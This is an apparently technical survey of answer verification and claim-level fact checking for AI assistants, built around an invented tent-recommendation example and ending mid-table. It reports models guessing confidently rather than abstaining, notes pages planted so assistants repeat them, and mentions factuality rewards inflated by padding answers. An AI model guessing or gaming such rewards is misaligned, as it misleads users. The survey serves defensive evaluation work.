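# Answer verification and citation-based fact checking as filters for AI-generated claims

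## What is being checked, and what a check can show

Answer verification and citation-based fact checking are methods for catching false statements in AI-generated text before a person reads it and acts on it. AI assistants answer almost any question fluently, but some of their answers contain wrong figures or refer to studies, products or web addresses that do not exist. A filter is a program that looks for these errors by comparing the statements and recommendations in a draft answer with outside evidence. It then releases, repairs or withholds the answer.

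The filter checks an answer after the model drafts it and before the user sees it. Because it needs only the text of the draft, it can check any model's answers, including those of a model whose maker keeps its inner workings secret. Many assistants show words as they generate them, but an operator who wants to check an answer first has to hold back a sentence at a time, or more often the whole draft, while the lookups run. This delay would be hard to justify if the newest models had stopped making things up, but they haven't.

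### How often leading models guess

Models still give false answers, and the clearest current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall. It is designed to measure how much a model knows separately from what the model does when it doesn't know. Each question has one short, exact answer that only an expert in the field would readily know. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model being tested has no search engine or documents, and is told to answer only when confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

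The figure of interest is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that fell short of correct. If $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of abstentions, then

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{i}{i + p + a}$$

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, calls this quantity the "hallucination rate". A rate of 59% means that, of the questions the model failed to get right, it answered 59% wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. The name is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are false.

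That 59% is the real figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at its highest effort setting. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found a rate of 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Google was then offering the two Gemini models only to selected users.

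Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58 correctly and, at its guessing rate of 11%, gives wrong answers to about 5 of the other 42. The Claude Opus 5.5 announcement gives a net score of 48 (correct minus incorrect answers per 100 questions) and a guessing rate of 50%, which together imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones. Leaving partial answers aside, about 7% of Carbon's definite answers and about 21% of Opus's are false, and users see them worded as confidently as the correct ones.

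These figures don't show how often models err in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues built the question set to be difficult for leading models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the current version as 3,000 private questions that models answer without tools. An assistant with web search would look up many of these facts. But it can also misread a page or accurately repeat a false one, and the test does not measure those errors.

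Waiting for newer models to guess less also looks like a poor plan. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) saw OpenAI's guessing rate fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor. Google's rate also rose, from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon, even as accuracy improved by ten points. An operator who picks a model for its low guessing rate would have to measure the rate again at every upgrade.

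### A draft answer and the terms for checking it

Take an invented case. A user planning a walking trip asks for a light tent for two, and the assistant drafts this:

> The Quillfell Tarn 2 is a good choice for two people on a wet-weather trek. It weighs 1.4 kg and costs $289. A review in *Upland Kit Notes* found that it stayed dry through a night of heavy rain. You can buy it at quillfell-outlet.example/tarn-2.

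(Internet standards reserve the ending .example for illustrations, so no real shop can stand at that address. Treat it as if one could.)

A **claim** is one statement in an answer that a checker can judge true or false on its own, such as "the Quillfell Tarn 2 weighs 1.4 kg". A **recommended item** is a product, package, shop, web address or contact detail that the answer tells the user to buy, install, open or use. The draft has two recommended items, the tent and the shop's address.

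**Evidence** is the text or record against which the filter checks a claim. For the weight, it might be the maker's specification sheet, and for the shop, the registry of web domains. **Retrieval** is finding the evidence, usually by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents. Evidence **supports** a claim if a reader who had only that evidence would accept the claim. This definition deliberately doesn't require the claim to be true, so a specification sheet with a misprint can support a false claim about the weight.

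The **verifier** is the model or program that decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It is often another language model, and it makes two kinds of mistakes. A **false acceptance** lets a false claim through, as when the tent weighs 1.9 kg and the filter passes "1.4 kg". A **false rejection** removes a true claim. This happens if the tent does weigh 1.4 kg, but the specification sheet gives the weight as 3 lb 1 oz and the verifier fails to convert the units. A filter that withholds every answer has no false acceptances, so neither error rate is very informative without the other.

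### Where the methods come from

Researchers worked on most of this long before chatbots, when question-answering systems were search engines that tried to return a short answer instead of a list of documents. The main contest for these systems was the question-answering track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes. According to NIST's *Common Elements among Tasks*, a system had to return an answer of at most 50 bytes (about 50 characters of English) and the identifier of a news article that supported it. Human assessors then judged each answer and article together as correct, incorrect or unsupported.

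An answer is "unsupported" if, for example, it gives the right year but cites an article from which a reader could not learn it. NIST's *QA Judgments* describes how the organizers scored such answers both ways, as wrong in a "strict" evaluation and as correct in a "lenient" one. Which score is appropriate depends on what the answer is for. The lenient score might suit a user who only wants the year, but a filter has to be strict because it can check the year only against the cited document.

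The assessors also accepted any answer that its document supported, even if the document was wrong, according to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*. This kind of checking still has that limit. The same slide reports that one assessor judged all the answers to a given question, and that questions averaged 309.4 different answer-document pairs. Later rules narrowed what assessors had to judge. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* reports that by 2002 systems had to return exact answers instead of the text snippets they had once returned.

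The Answer Validation Exercise aimed to hand the assessor's job to a machine. It began in 2006 as a pilot task at CLEF, a European series of evaluations for multilingual search. The *Overview of the CLEF 2006 Multilingual Question Answering Track* describes it as a voluntary exercise to promote programs that validate other systems' answers. Each program received an answer and a snippet of text. The question and answer were combined into one statement, called the "hypothesis", so "How much does the Tarn 2 weigh?" and "1.4 kg" would become "The Tarn 2 weighs 1.4 kg". The program then had to decide whether the snippet **entails** the hypothesis, meaning that a person who read the snippet would conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true. This is looser than entailment in logic, which requires certainty, and for practical purposes it is the same relation as support. Peñas, Rodrigo and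 colleagues (2007) reported on the first round in *Overview of the Answer Validation Exercise 2006*, and the exercise was still running in 2008, when Rodrigo, Peñas and Verdejo wrote *Overview of the Answer Validation Exercise 2008*.

**Answer verification** means deciding whether a given text supports a proposed answer, and rejecting the answer if it does not. Automated fact checking, or **fact verification**, developed separately and starts with a claim, such as a sentence from a politician's speech, but no document to check it against. The checker must first retrieve evidence, then label the claim supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. FEVER, a large collection of test claims written from Wikipedia, became a standard benchmark for this task. The third label is important for a filter because failing to find evidence does not make a claim false.

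A filter for an AI assistant must be able to check answers against given sources and to find sources itself. When the assistant has drafted its answer from web pages it found, the filter can test the draft against those pages, as at CLEF. If the assistant answered from memory, the filter first has to find a source.

### Three questions

Much confusion about these filters comes from mistaking one kind of check for another. A green tick next to a citation might mean that the page loads, that it says what the answer claims, or that somebody trusts it.

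1. Does the thing exist?
2. Does a source say what the answer claims?
3. Does that source deserve belief?

An **existence check** deals with the first. It looks up whether a registry lists a name or whether an address responds, which requires no understanding of language. Suppose the filter looks up the review in *Upland Kit Notes*. The magazine exists, the address opens, and the page carries a review of the Quillfell Tarn 2, but the tester describes waking at three in the morning in a wet sleeping bag. The citation passes the existence check even though the claim attached to it is the opposite of what the tester wrote, because detecting the contradiction requires reading the page.

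Now suppose that the review does say that the tent stayed dry all night. A verifier compares the review with the claim and correctly reports support. But the reviewer never slept in the tent. The manufacturer paid for the text, or somebody planted the page so that AI assistants would repeat it. The TREC assessors would have accepted this answer under their own rule. Comparing the claim with the page can't reveal the problem, because the two match. The filter needs information from elsewhere, such as who owns the site and whether reviewers with no connection to it found the same thing.

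Even a good answer to the third question doesn't show that the claim is true. A careful magazine with no advertisers may have accurately weighed the tent at 1.4 kg two years ago, before the maker switched to a heavier fabric. The magazine would still be trustworthy, but its figure would be out of date.

A failed check is no more conclusive than a passed one. A tent that went on sale last week may have no reviews, and a small workshop may sell good tents without appearing in any product database. When a claim fails for lack of support, the result shows only that the filter could not support it with the evidence it had. Whether to withhold the claim anyway is a decision about risk. Withholding may be sensible for a shop address that will receive a card number but wrong for a remark about the weather.

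### What could be wrong with the tent

Going through the draft piece by piece turns up more ways to fail than its four sentences suggest.

- The tent itself may not exist. Perhaps Quillfell makes a Tarn 1 and a Tarn 3, and the model filled in the gap. Or the Tarn 2 was real and the company has dropped it.
- The weight may be a plausible number for a tent of this type and nothing more. It may also be a real number for something else: the one-person version, or the tent without its pegs and poles.
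- The price may have been right on the day somebody wrote it down. It could be a sale price, or a price from another country, and the shop at the end of the link may charge something different.
- The review can go wrong at each of the three questions. There may be no such magazine. The magazine may never have tested this tent, or may have tested it and found a leak. Or the review may say just what the draft reports and be an advertisement.
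- The shop's address may be one that nobody ever registered, or one that worked until the shop closed. The home page may open while the page for the tent does not. Worst, the address may lead to a working copy of a real shop, built to collect payment details.
- "A good choice" is an opinion, and no registry or specification sheet will settle it. It does rest on claims that a filter could check, for instance that two adults fit inside and that the fabric is waterproof.

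Some errors are in how the pieces of an answer are connected. The tent can be real, its weight correct and the shop honest, while the link opens a page that sells a different model. Or the rain test may have happened, but with the Tarn 3. Each piece would pass a separate check, and the error is in the word "it", which ties the weight, price, review and link to one tent.

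## Splitting an answer into claims and recommended items

A verifier that checks a whole tent recommendation at once can return only one verdict, so it can't separate a correct weight from a shop that doesn't exist. A filter therefore first splits the draft into parts that can each pass or fail, while keeping track of what pronouns such as "it" refer to.

### From draft to parts

A language model, here called the splitter, does most of the splitting by following a written prompt. It first picks out the sentences that contain something to check. It leaves out text such as "I hope this helps", which makes no claim, and "a good choice", which is an opinion.

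The splitter then rewrites the remaining sentences so each makes sense alone, a step called **decontextualization**. "It weighs 1.4 kg" becomes "The Quillfell Tarn 2 weighs 1.4 kg", because a search without the name could turn up any object of that weight. Some systems do this after splitting. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports its best results from doing it before splitting, as a separate step. Results were worse when the model skipped it or did it silently while splitting.

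Deciding how finely to split an answer is harder. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires each claim to be indivisible, but Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, object that there is no natural point at which to stop dividing. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into a claim about each state, and eventually into "California exists". The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) has a more practical rule, which is to split two joined statements if they could get different verdicts and to keep dates, quantities and negations attached. Under that rule, the tent's weight and price are separate claims, while "a night of heavy rain" stays whole.

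The tent draft then comes apart like this:

1. The Quillfell Tarn 2 weighs 1.4 kg.
2. The Quillfell Tarn 2 costs $289 [at quillfell-outlet.example].
3. *Upland Kit Notes* has published a review of the Quillfell Tarn 2.
4. That *Upland Kit Notes* review found that the Quillfell Tarn 2 stayed dry through a night of heavy rain.
5. The page at quillfell-outlet.example/tarn-2 sells the Quillfell Tarn 2.

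The brackets mark a guess, since the draft doesn't name the shop that charges $289. Claim 4 keeps the words "review found" because without them it would be a general statement about the tent, and the draft covers only one night.

That leaves the opinion and the two recommended items: the tent and the shop's address. Recommended items need their own search, because splitters built for fact checking tend to throw them away. The sentence filter that Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, describe discards imperatives along with opinions, and "Buy it at quillfell-outlet.example" is an imperative. A simple pattern search over the draft will find web addresses, prices, phone numbers and install commands whatever the splitter does. (For software, the search should take the name from the install command, since the name in an import line can differ.)

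The same search can also check the splitter. If "$289" is in the draft but in none of the claims, the splitter has left out information.

### FActScore and its average

The usual starting point is the atomic fact, which *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. Min, Krishna and colleagues considered whole sentences too coarse because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

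Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected a machine-made split of each biography, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the set of atomic facts in an answer $y$, and $C$ is the source, the answer's score is the share of its facts that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

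A system's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it doesn't decline. ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether a fact is supported, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but shopping advice doesn't. Suppose the first four claims about the tent are true and the fifth is false because the web address leads to a fraudulent copy of a real shop. The answer still scores 0.8, even though a user who buys the tent there would have their card number stolen.

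Padding an answer can also raise its average. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) studied a training method that rewards a model for supported claims and found that the reward rose with the number of true but off-topic statements in an answer. A filter should act on the verdict for each part rather than on the average, which is for comparing models.

### What SAFE, VeriScore and Claimify changed

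FActScore's splitter doesn't replace pronouns with names, so it produces facts such as "His notable film credits include The Game". This is harmless when the checker already has the subject's Wikipedia page. But SAFE, a 2024 method that searches Google for evidence, needs every claim to name its subject.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) examines how SAFE splits an answer into claims. SAFE reuses FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged, asks a model to replace vague references, and then drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question. When Song and colleagues ran it on five texts, the last step removed 11% of 211 claims. More than half of the removed claims were relevant, and a filter that used this step would let those relevant claims reach the user unchecked.

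VeriScore, Song and colleagues' own method, extracts only checkable claims. Each claim describes one event or state, with any necessary details of time and place. The splitter is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so it can resolve pronouns such as "it" while extracting claims. Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. They complained that SAFE kept opinions ("I am 1000% better") and trivia ("3.2 is a number"). But Song and colleagues had asked them to choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce.

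Claimify, from Metropolitansky and Larson, adds a test for ambiguity. One of their examples is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies gained in both fields, or that each gained in one. If the surrounding text would lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify rewrites the sentence accordingly. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It then splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts inferred words in brackets, as in claim 2 above.

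Leaving an ambiguous sentence out of the check is reasonable when scoring a model. A filter that did this would let the sentence through unchecked, so it should return the sentence to the assistant for rewording instead.

### How well the splitters do

Metropolitansky and Larson also made the most useful comparison. They ran four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the splitter each time. The fourth method, DnD, splits and decontextualizes in one prompt. All figures are percentages.

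| Method | Claims that follow from the draft | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out | Claims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 80.6 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 | 78.3 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 | 78.2 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 | 19.5 | 78.4 |

The context test compares the results of searching for evidence on two versions of each claim, the original and one with as much context as possible. About 11% of Claimify's claims got a different verdict once the context was restored. Another 8% got the same verdict, but from evidence that didn't support the fuller version. For example, one sentence calls Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If the claim is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a man who designs buildings supports it.

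Metropolitansky and Larson built both Claimify and the test used to evaluate it. A model did most of the scoring, but it mostly agreed with them on the samples they checked by hand. The large differences in the results are probably real. VeriScore's claims are clean, but it misses 44% of the checkable details.

Whether missed claims matter more than badly worded ones depends on the purpose. *Peerify* (2026), which compares splitters on claims from peer reviews, argues that a missed claim only reduces coverage, while a badly worded one confuses the verifier. This is right for a benchmark, but in a filter, a false claim that the splitter misses is a false acceptance, while a badly worded claim is more likely to cause an unnecessary rejection. An operator worried about fake shops should therefore prefer the splitter that misses less and accept the extra lookups.

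Newer models make few outright mistakes when splitting answers into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one factual error and 13 claims that made no sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 splits of veterinary answers, five of which slightly changed the original meaning.

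Claim splitting is not always repeatable. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, fewer than half yielded the same list of claims both times. Anyone auditing a filter will need the list it originally used, because running the splitter again may produce a different one.

### When to leave a sentence whole

Splitting can make checking less accurate. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) gave a model short claims together with the evidence needed to judge them. They measured its performance with F1, a score out of 100 that both false acceptances and false rejections lower. The model scored 86.2 when it judged each claim whole. When the claims were split first, it scored 85.9 with their own splitting method, 83.6 with VeriScore's and 81.1 with RefChecker's, which cuts text into subject-relation-object triples.

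Part of the reason is that errors accumulate when a sentence passes only if all its parts pass. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects a true sentence split into four claims is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

*MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting also made GPT-4 two to four times as expensive to use, with almost no change in accuracy. But these tests supplied the evidence in advance, so they couldn't show whether a narrower claim helps a search engine find the right page.

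In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complicated rumors from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the passages relevant to each one. Splitting helped when the verifier received each claim's own passages, but when it received the same evidence for every claim, splitting did not improve the results and often made them worse.

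This suggests that a filter should split an answer where its parts need different evidence. The tent's weight and price should be split because the weight comes from a specification sheet and the price from a shop. The rain test needs only the review, so it can stay in one piece. Wang and colleagues automate a similar choice by mapping which names and things in a sentence are linked. Their program checks the sentence whole if the links form one compact group, and checks the links individually if they form a long chain or separate groups.

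### What gets lost

Liu and colleagues use the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a splitter reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", the verifier may wrongly reject it, because a source that counts the overseas departments will give a higher number. They avoid this by storing the core statement with its qualifiers attached, so that the verifier can reject the year without rejecting the population.

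**Order and connection.** A text can mislead even when every part of it is true. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took accurate summaries of books and television episodes, shuffled the events and had a model write each shuffled version as a smooth story. In one example, a man's violence appears to result from a woman's outing with somebody else, although the violence came before the outing.

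They then measured how often a checker would score an accurate summary above a shuffled one. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the same small model reading the whole text at once reached 64%. A stronger model might read the whole text better, but no model can recover the order of events from a list of separately checked facts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact checking, found no criterion in the literature under which splitting a claim preserves its truth. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) partly addresses this by checking each small fact again with the full claim beside it.

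If the assistant wrote that the tent weighs 14 kg, the splitter might correct this to 1.4 kg. The verifier would then confirm the corrected figure while the user read the wrong one. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore tells its splitter to copy every claim as written, however implausible. Copying claims exactly conflicts somewhat with replacing "it" with "the Quillfell Tarn 2". Putting the added words in brackets is a good compromise because it keeps them separate from the assistant's own.

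Some of the claims extracted from an answer are opinions that look like facts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two annotators agreed that 24 of 300 extracted "claims" were not claims. A verifier checking "the Tarn 2 is a good choice" will usually find a page that supports it, and the filter then marks a matter of taste as supported.

**Omissions.** Checking the claims extracted from a draft can't reveal what the draft leaves out. The five claims can all be correct, but the recommendation is still poor if half of all Tarn 2 owners report snapped poles. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) tests for omissions by retrieving documents about the question, extracting facts from them, rating the facts for importance and measuring how many the answer covers.

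On one set of questions, 33% of the claims in GPT-4o-mini's answers had support, but the answers covered only 7% of the reference facts. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and no answer should include every reference fact. A filter could use the method more narrowly and search for recalls and common complaints about each recommended item, then check whether the draft mentions them.

### "The best tent under £200"

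If the assistant had written "the best tent under £200" instead of "a good choice", it would have been making a claim about every tent on sale below that price. A checker would have to decide what "best" means, list the competing tents, find their current prices and compare them.

Replacing "best" with "lightest" fixes only the first problem. A single lighter tent at £190 would refute the claim, but supporting it requires a complete list, which hardly any source provides. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, reports a related difficulty with comparisons, which require the checker to verify several quantities and then reason across them.

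The practical solution is to reword the claim so that a source could confirm or refute it. A reader can check "the lightest of the eight two-person tents that *Upland Kit Notes* tested in May" from one page. The same is true of "*Upland Kit Notes* named it the best tent under £200", provided the answer presents this as the magazine's opinion.

### Where each part should go

Once the draft is split into claims and recommended items, most of them can be checked without a language model. Questions such as whether a registry lists a domain or whether a quoted sentence appears on a page have fixed answers.

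| Part of the answer | Where to send it | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a product, shop or package | Lookup in a catalog or registry | Whether it is the one the assistant meant, and any good |
| Web address or contact detail | Lookup, then a request to the address | Who runs it, and whether they are honest |
| Weight, price or date | Text match after converting units | Whether the figure is current and belongs to this model |
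| Direct quotation or title | Text match against the cited page | Whether the context changes its meaning |
| Sum or comparison of known figures | Calculation | Whether the figures are right |
| Finding in the assistant's own words | Model's judgment of the passage | Whether the source deserves belief |
| Link between parts ("it", "because", "after") | Model's judgment of the full sentence | Whether the source has the connection right |
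| "Best", "lightest", "only" | Lookup of rivals, then calculation | What "best" means, and which rivals are missing |
| Opinion | No verdict; check the facts it rests on | The opinion |

Fixed rules give the same result each time, cost very little to run and fail in ways that an engineer can trace. If a rule rejects the tent's weight because the specification sheet says 3 lb 1 oz, an engineer can add a unit conversion to prevent that error from recurring. When a model makes the same mistake, the cause may be the prompt, the passage or chance, and a fix may not last. Rules can also be very strict. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with figures from company filings and does the arithmetic with a solver, a program that tests whether a set of numerical conditions can all hold. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems compared with it accepted between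 6 and 92. The result covers only incorrect claims, so it doesn't show how many correct ones VeriFin rejected.

A rule checks only what it was written to check. A text match can find "1.4 kg" on the specification sheet of the one-person version even when the claim is about a different version. Somebody also has to decide whether 1.39 kg (3 lb 1 oz) counts as 1.4. Passing every rule doesn't make a part of the answer trustworthy, since a well-built fake shop passes every lookup in the table.

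Fixed rules also depend on the splitter for their input, so if it extracts the wrong name, the lookup will return the same wrong answer every time. Where possible, the program should copy names and addresses from the draft character by character and use the model only for the parts that need interpretation. In the tent draft, the program would look up the tent, the magazine and the shop, match the weight and price, and ask a model whether the review describes a dry night in this tent.

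## Checking a proposed answer against the text it came from

A typical task for answer verification is deciding whether the *Upland Kit Notes* review describes a dry night in the Quillfell Tarn 2. The verifier receives a question $q$, a proposed answer $a$ and a passage $d$, and returns a support score $s(q, a, d)$ between 0 and 1. The filter accepts the answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold and rejects it otherwise. Some verifiers return only the verdict, without a score.

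Because this check doesn't look for new evidence, it can only show whether the assistant correctly used the evidence it had.

### Questions that the passage can't answer

Early reading-comprehension systems were bad at rejecting answers because nobody tested them on it. In the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), every question had an answer in the accompanying paragraph, so a system could score well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question.

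Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions to the SQuAD dataset that its paragraphs don't answer. Paid workers wrote the questions and had to make sure each paragraph contained a plausible but wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. When asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", a system that looks for the name of a law will find the 1940 act instead.

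The best system tested scored 66.3 on the new version, SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people. This F1 score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer, and full credit for abstaining when there is no answer. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. When systems did answer an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the decoy the worker intended.

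### Reading first, then verifying

Systems of that time did estimate the chance that a question had no answer, but they did so in the same calculation that chose the answer. The probabilities of all the candidate phrases and of "no answer" had to add up to 1, so overconfidence in a phrase automatically pushed the "no answer" probability down. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Read + Verify*, gave the second opinion to a separate model:

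1. A reader picks the most plausible phrase from the passage, even if the question looks unanswerable. It also gives a probability $p_r$ that there is no answer.
2. A verifier receives the question, the phrase and the one sentence that contains it, and gives its own probability $p_v$.
3. The system abstains if $(p_r + p_v)/2$ is above a threshold.

Hu and colleagues limited the verifier to one sentence because the mismatch that matters often involves just a few words, as when the question is about the decline of rainforests and the passage describes their spread. Adding the verifier raised accuracy at detecting unanswerable questions from 73.1% to 77.1%, and F1 from 69.1 to 71.5. With a stronger reader, the F1 gain was only about one point.

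The breakdown of errors is less encouraging for a filter, though. The verifier helped mostly by reducing unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 17.0% of all questions to 11.3%, while wrong answers rose from 16.1% to 20.2%. Some of those "wrong" answers differed from the reference only in wording. Hu and colleagues set the threshold to maximize F1, which rewards answering more questions. A stricter threshold would have reduced wrong answers but given up some of that gain.

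They also examined 50 unanswerable questions that the full system got wrong. None involved a "not" or a "never", and only 8% involved opposites such as "increase" and "decrease". In 46%, the passage contradicted nothing but lacked the information needed to answer. This weakness matters for an assistant that searches the web, because it will often retrieve a page on the right subject that doesn't cover the point in question. *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Yang and Zhao, 2020) later used a similar two-stage design, with a quick reading for a first judgment and a closer one to verify the answer.

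### Turning the question and answer into a statement

The Answer Validation Exercise treated verification as a test of entailment in 2006, but the entailment programs of the time were weak. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, tried the same approach with much better models. (NLI, natural language inference, is the newer name for testing entailment.) Their method has three steps.

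1. One model merges the question and the answer. "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place?" and "Ted Danson" become "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place."
2. Another decontextualizes the sentence that the answer came from, so that "The series" becomes "The series The Good Place".
3. An entailment model decides whether the sentence entails the statement.

Here the verifier rejects the answer, even though it is correct. According to the sentence, Danson plays Michael, who welcomes the heroine to a heaven-like place, but nothing in it identifies Michael as the villain. The TREC assessors would have called such an answer unsupported, and a filter should reject it too.

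On SQuAD 2.0, an entailment model that had never trained on the dataset rejected 78.5% of the answers proposed for unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 answers and its passages fail to support 100 of them. At these rates, the verifier would stop about 79 of the unsupported answers and let 21 through, but it would also withhold about 158 of the 900 supported ones. About 3% of the released answers would be unsupported, down from 10% of the drafts. Whether that improvement is worth withholding twice as many supported answers as unsupported ones depends on how the answers will be used.

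General entailment training wasn't enough for ranking answers by confidence. Chen and colleagues got their best results by adding training examples made from question-answering data and combining the entailment score with the question-answering model's confidence score. This raised average F1 across five datasets from 81.6 to 87.1 on the fifth of questions with the highest confidence scores.

They then manually reviewed 300 of the verifier's errors, 100 from each of three datasets. The merging and rewriting steps caused fewer than 10 of each 100. Many of the rest were correct rejections that had been counted as errors. In 23 of the 100 cases from Natural Questions and 42 of the 100 from TriviaQA, the reader gave the right answer but took it from the wrong passage.

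### A supported answer to a different question

In one error, the question was "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the reader answered "Mike Pence". The merging step turned this into "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States." A passage from his time in office fully supports that statement, but the user asked for an age, which the check no longer covers. Chen and colleagues' sample from Natural Questions had three errors in the merging step, all of them false acceptances.

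A current language model would seldom merge a question so clumsily, but splitting a draft into claims can cause the same problem. Suppose a user asks what the Tarn 2 weighs with its pegs and poles, and the assistant replies "1.4 kg". The splitter produces the claim "The Quillfell Tarn 2 weighs 1.4 kg", but the specification sheet gives that weight for the tent without pegs and poles. A hasty verifier accepts the claim, and even a careful one may, because the claim no longer mentions the pegs and poles.

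The verifier should see the user's original question and judge separately whether the passage supports the answer and whether the answer addresses that question. A fixed rule can handle part of the second check, such as requiring a number with a unit for "How old" and "How much does it weigh" questions.

Some questions have several supported answers. In *A2SEARCH*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. They collected answers from five search models, kept those that differed from the official answers, and had four language models vote on whether the search results supported each one. They found that 27.6% of the training questions had more than one valid answer. That figure depends on how well the models judge support, which is itself in question here, but ambiguous questions are clearly not rare. A verifier can't resolve the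 ambiguity by accepting or rejecting an answer, so the assistant has to state which reading of the question it has answered.

### Language models as verifiers

The older verifiers needed a separate model for each step. A current language model can take the question, answer and passage in a single prompt, so the design problem is now deciding what the model should do before it gives a verdict.

Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, tested questions whose answers are lists, such as action comedies from Taiwan. Their prompt has the model fill in a form for each candidate film, with quotations in favor, quotations against, the reasoning, and finally "true" or "false". The verdict comes last because a language model writes from beginning to end, so any evidence it wrote after the verdict could justify the verdict but not change it.

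They also tested a separate verification step, in which the model judged each candidate again using only the documents cited for it.

**A smaller model can answer the question again.** In *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a large model drafts an answer with citations. A smaller model then answers the same question using only the cited documents, not the draft. If the two answers are similar enough, the system accepts the draft. If not, it keeps the parts on which they agree, gives the large model more documents and tries again, up to four rounds in all.

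Good citations should let even a weak model reach the right answer. A small model also has less knowledge of its own to rely on, so a missing or irrelevant citation is more likely to lead it to a wrong answer.

Two details of CaLM would need changing for use in a filter. First, it measures similarity by counting shared pairs of neighboring words, and requires a score of at least 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the dataset. "The Tarn 2 weighs 1.4 kg" and "The Tarn 2 weighs 1.9 kg" share three of their five word pairs, for a score of 0.6, so the method would treat them as agreeing. Second, if the models still disagree after the last round, CaLM releases the latest draft anyway.

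**A search agent can compare its own candidate answers.** A search agent is an assistant that decides for itself what to look up next, and it may reach different answers when it researches the same question several times. *STEC* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups the searches by answer and compiles a summary for each answer, with supporting evidence, conflicting evidence and the chain of reasoning. A verifier then compares the summaries and picks an answer. It gives only minor weight to how many searches reached each answer, which is sensible because five searches can all rely on the same bad page.

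The table shows what each method gained, with all scores out of 100. The CaLM rows use GPT-3.5 as the large model.

| Method | What the score measures | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence listed before the verdict (Scales and colleagues) | F1 on list questions | 67 | 81 |
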